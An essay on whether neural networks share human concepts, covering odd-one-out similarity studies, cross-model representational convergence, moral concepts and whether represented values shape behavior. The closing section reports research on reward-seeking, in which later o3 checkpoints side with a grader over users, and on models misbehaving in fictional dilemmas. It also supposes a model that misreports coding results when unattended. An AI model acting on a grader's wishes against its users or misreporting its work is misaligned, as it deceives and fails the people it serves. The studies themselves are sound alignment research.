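A simple way to compare a network with people is to show both of them three pictures and ask which one doesn't belong. Psychologists have collected 4.7 million such judgments from 12,340 people, using pictures of 1,854 objects, in a dataset called THINGS. A network doesn't have to answer in words. Researchers calculate the similarity *S* of each pair of pictures from the network's representations, and the odd one out is whichever picture is not in the most similar pair. They can also turn the similarities into probabilities. For pictures *i*, *j* and *k*, the probability that *i* and *j* belong together is

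exp(*S*ᵢⱼ) / [exp(*S*ᵢⱼ) + exp(*S*ᵢₖ) + exp(*S*ⱼₖ)].

If a fox and a cat have a similarity of 2, the fox and a starfish 1, and the cat and the starfish 0, then the starfish is the odd one out with probability 7.39/(7.39 + 2.72 + 1), or about 67%.

Most people do choose the starfish when shown photographs of these three animals. Lampinen and Greff (2025), in *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do*, report that most vision models choose the cat because they give too much weight to superficial features such as background color. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) studied this mismatch in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, a project led from Google DeepMind. They collected three types of new judgments and compared the networks' choices with the most common human answer. Random guessing would match that answer a third of the time.

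| Pictures | Agreement among people | Networks before retraining | Networks after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| From very different categories | 62% | 36–57% | 66–69% |
| All from one category | 66% | 46–63% | 59–63% |
| Two from one category, one from another | 89% | 70–94% | up to 93% |

A network can score higher than the rate at which people agree with each other because it only has to match the majority. If 70% of people choose the starfish and 30% choose the cat, a network that always chooses the starfish matches the majority every time, while two randomly chosen people agree only 58% of the time.

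The worst result before retraining, 36%, came from a network that had learned to sort photographs into labeled categories. This is probably because such training penalizes mistaking a poodle for a truck no more than mistaking it for a retriever, so it does little to teach the network that poodles and retrievers are both animals. Before retraining, the network's representations of lizards were close to those of some plants and fruits with similar textures or backgrounds.

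These results seem to contradict Koepke and colleagues, who found that networks share broad categories but differ in the details. But they mostly used DINOv2, a vision model trained without labels, which had the best score for very different categories, 57%. How far a network shares our broad categories evidently depends a good deal on its training.

Muttenthaler and colleagues couldn't simply train large networks on THINGS, because it has too few pictures and the networks would have memorized them. They started with SigLIP, a network that had learned from pictures paired with text, and left all of its weights alone. To its output *x* they added one adjustable step,

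*x*′ = *Wx* + *b*,

and chose the numbers in *W* and *b* to reproduce the human judgments, including how divided people were. They also penalized changes that would disturb which pictures were already close together. The resulting "teacher" agreed with people on 61.7% of new THINGS judgments, when the best possible figure was about 66.7%.

They then used the teacher to sort about a million photographs into 500 clusters. To build the AligNet dataset, they drew ten million sets of three pictures, two from one cluster and one from another, and recorded the teacher's probabilities for each set. They then retrained other networks to give the same probabilities. In the retrained networks, the representations of lizards moved closer to those of other animals and away from those of fruit. The networks also became uncertain about the same pictures that people were uncertain about. For pictures from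 very different categories, the correlation between a network's uncertainty and the time people took to answer rose from at most 0.18 to about 0.5.

The retrained networks were also better at other tasks. Muttenthaler and colleagues tested four networks on ten sets of pictures, giving them a single labeled example of each category, and accuracy improved in 32 of the 40 cases. On photographs that tend to fool vision models, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points. These gains are practical, but people devised the categories in all of these tests, which favors a network that sorts things as people do, so the results are weak evidence that a mind with other purposes would benefit from our categories.

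The teacher is the experiment's best evidence on whether machines have our concepts. The added step only reweights and mixes numbers that SigLIP already produced, so most of what the teacher needed to judge like a person must already have been in those numbers. But as with the theorem about natural latents, being able to work out a concept from a network doesn't mean the network was using it. People also had to provide millions of judgments before anyone knew which mixture to look for.

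### A shared world or shared data

People took nearly all of these photographs and wrote nearly all of the text. Critics of the Platonic hypothesis therefore argue that networks resemble one another because they learn from the same human record. Someone who points a camera at a dog has already decided where the dog begins and ends, and that it is worth photographing. Satellite images and medical scans broaden the record, but people also designed the satellites and scanners and chose where to aim them.

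Language models give some support to this explanation. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that the similarity among most of the models it tested looks more like a result of shared statistics in the training data than of a "platonic" abstraction, though it leaves the question open. It also finds that, by one measure, three models with the same general design resembled one another more than they resembled a model with a different design. Design predicted similarity better than the source of the data did, so shared data can't fully explain the similarity.

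Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, trained the same network from scratch on ten million everyday photographs, ten million satellite images or ten million microscope images of cells. They measured how well each network's activity predicted the brain activity of people looking at ordinary pictures. Image type, network size and amount of training all affected the match, and the largest networks trained on the greatest number of everyday photographs predicted brain activity best. This fits the shared-data explanation, but the test favored that explanation because the people being scanned saw only ordinary pictures.

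During training, the networks also came to resemble the brain's early visual areas before they resembled its frontal areas. If that holds more generally, a network might match human perception long before it interprets what it sees as people do.

Evidence from models that weren't trained on human records such as photographs points the other way. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, and researchers still found many human chess concepts in it. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins. Some take a molecule as input in the form of a string of letters and others take the positions of its atoms in space, but their representations matched better than those of vision and language models had in the original study. The better a model predicted the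 energy of a material, the more its representations resembled those of the best model.

The agreement had limits. On structures very different from those in their training data, nearly all the models collapsed onto similar representations that contained little information, so they were alike mainly in what they left out. Models trained on the same data also clustered together more strongly than models with the same design. The evidence therefore supports convergence among systems that have learned about the same subject, but offers little support for it among systems whose subjects barely overlap.

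In *Shared Geometry Is Not Shared Physics*, Duraphe, Kannappan and colleagues (2026) tested how useful this kind of agreement is in astronomy. They gave 36 trained models observations of the same objects from different telescopes and surveys. All 139 comparisons showed more agreement about neighbors than chance would produce. They then used a simple formula to predict redshift, the stretching of a galaxy's light that indicates its distance, from the models' representations. Within a survey, the formula accounted for about half of the variation in redshift. Applied to the other survey's representations of the same galaxies, the formula did worse in every case than guessing the average.

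Two maps can show the same towns next to each other even though one has north at the top and the other has it on the left, but a rule that towns higher on the page are colder works only on the first map. The result from Duraphe and colleagues means that someone who had found "harm" in one network couldn't assume that the same detector would work in another, even if both networks represented nearly the same situations as similar. They allowed no adjustment between networks, so their result doesn't rule out a translation.

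Finding the translation may require help from people. Earlier researchers had matched image and text networks without using any pictures paired with captions, by relying on the shape of the two maps. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters for Cross-Modal Alignment*, tried this on five datasets. It worked for one set of everyday photographs and failed for the other four, which included environmental sounds, chest X-rays and CT scans. Medical images were the hardest because only a small part of their variation was shared with the text. But when Sun and colleagues supplied 200 pairs of scans and reports, their method outperformed a network trained from start to finish on such pairs. If human values make up a small part of a machine's model of the world, we should expect to need examples, though perhaps not a huge number.

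### Abstract and moral concepts

The experiments described so far used objects, galaxies, molecules and scans, so they give only hints about more abstract concepts such as consent, which can't be photographed. Before retraining, vision models did worst on judgments that depended on broad categories such as animals. Herbst and colleagues found that language models' agreement with a vision model correlated with their scores on factual and scientific questions, but not significantly with their scores on math problems. Both results suggest that networks overlap less on concepts that depend less on appearance. But "animal" is much less abstract than "fair", so these results hardly settle whether the overlap is even weaker for moral concepts.

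Researchers could use the odd-one-out method with stories instead of pictures. In the first story, Tom breaks his promise to drive a friend to the airport because he stops to help an injured cyclist. In the second, he breaks it because he overslept. In the third, he keeps it and leaves the cyclist in the road. Someone who cares most about promises will pick the third story as the odd one out, while someone who cares most about whether Tom behaved well will pick the first.

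A network trained the way AligNet's networks were would learn to match the majority's answers, or at best how people's answers divide. That is reasonable for judgments about things like starfish. Muttenthaler and colleagues warn that human judgments may vary across individuals and cultures and contain contradictions, so perfect agreement with them may not always be desirable.

Language models have learned from a vast amount of human argument about right and wrong, so it would be surprising if they didn't represent our moral concepts fairly well. The shared-data explanation gives a reason to expect human concepts in any system that learns mostly from human text, but no reason to expect them in a system that learned without it. Language models therefore can't support the claim that any powerful mind would have the concept of fairness, because their training text already contained it.

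### From representing a value to acting on it

A network can contain information that it doesn't use. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports a study of 16 language models, from eight families of designs, on 800 reasoning problems. The models' shared representations contained information relevant to the problems, but the models did not use it to solve them. For example, if one layer of a network computes a number and every later layer multiplies it by zero, a researcher can read the number, but it has no effect on what the network does. So even if researchers found the concept of fairness in the hospital's machine, the machine could still assign shifts exactly as it would without that concept.

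A concept may also affect behavior without being the goal of that behavior. In reinforcement learning, a grader scores what a model does, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. Højmark and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, tested whether a model follows the grader's wishes or those of its users or developers. The team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, took versions of OpenAI's model o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions sided more with the grader.

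Suppose the grader wants short answers and the users want thorough ones. A version that has learned both facts and still writes short answers hasn't misunderstood the users. Højmark and colleagues taught every version about the conflict, so ignorance doesn't obviously explain the change between early and late versions. The later versions may have learned the lesson about the grader more firmly than the one about the users, which would complicate the comparison. But the simplest reading is that the training changed whose wishes the versions acted on. This is discouraging for a system that represents what people want but doesn't act on it, because more training of the same kind widened the gap between the two.

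Other training can narrow it. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) trained older versions of Anthropic's model Claude in several ways and tested whether they misbehaved in fictional dilemmas. Training the model directly on cases like those in the test improved its score but not its results on separate audits of its behavior. Training it to advise people who faced ethical dilemmas of their own cut its misbehavior on the test to about zero, even though giving advice is quite different from being in the dilemma. Training on stories about AI systems that behave well also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, in which Anthropic sets out how Claude should act and why.

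The result of the direct training is what one would expect if the model had learned which answers a particular test rewards. Its concept of right and wrong, whatever it was, had no more influence elsewhere than before. The advice training is more encouraging, because the model practiced applying ethical concepts to other people's choices and its own choices changed. The training may have connected a concept the model already had to its behavior, or it may have improved the concept. Kutasov and colleagues measured only behavior, which can't distinguish between these explanations. The result also comes from one test, on models that Anthropic has since replaced.

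Such success is apparently not typical. In December 2026, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is a researcher's summary, not an experiment, but Anthropic has tried many such methods, and the summary matches what happened when Kutasov and colleagues trained directly on test cases.

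Dennett attributes values to a system according to how much they help predict its behavior, so it matters how narrowly a value applies. Suppose a model is scrupulously honest in conversation but misreports its results when it writes code unattended. "It values honesty" would then need so many exceptions that "it is honest in conversation" would be a better description. Honesty in conversation is also a real pattern, and it may involve exactly our concept of honesty. But anyone who relied on the broader description would wrongly expect the model to report its results honestly when coding unattended.
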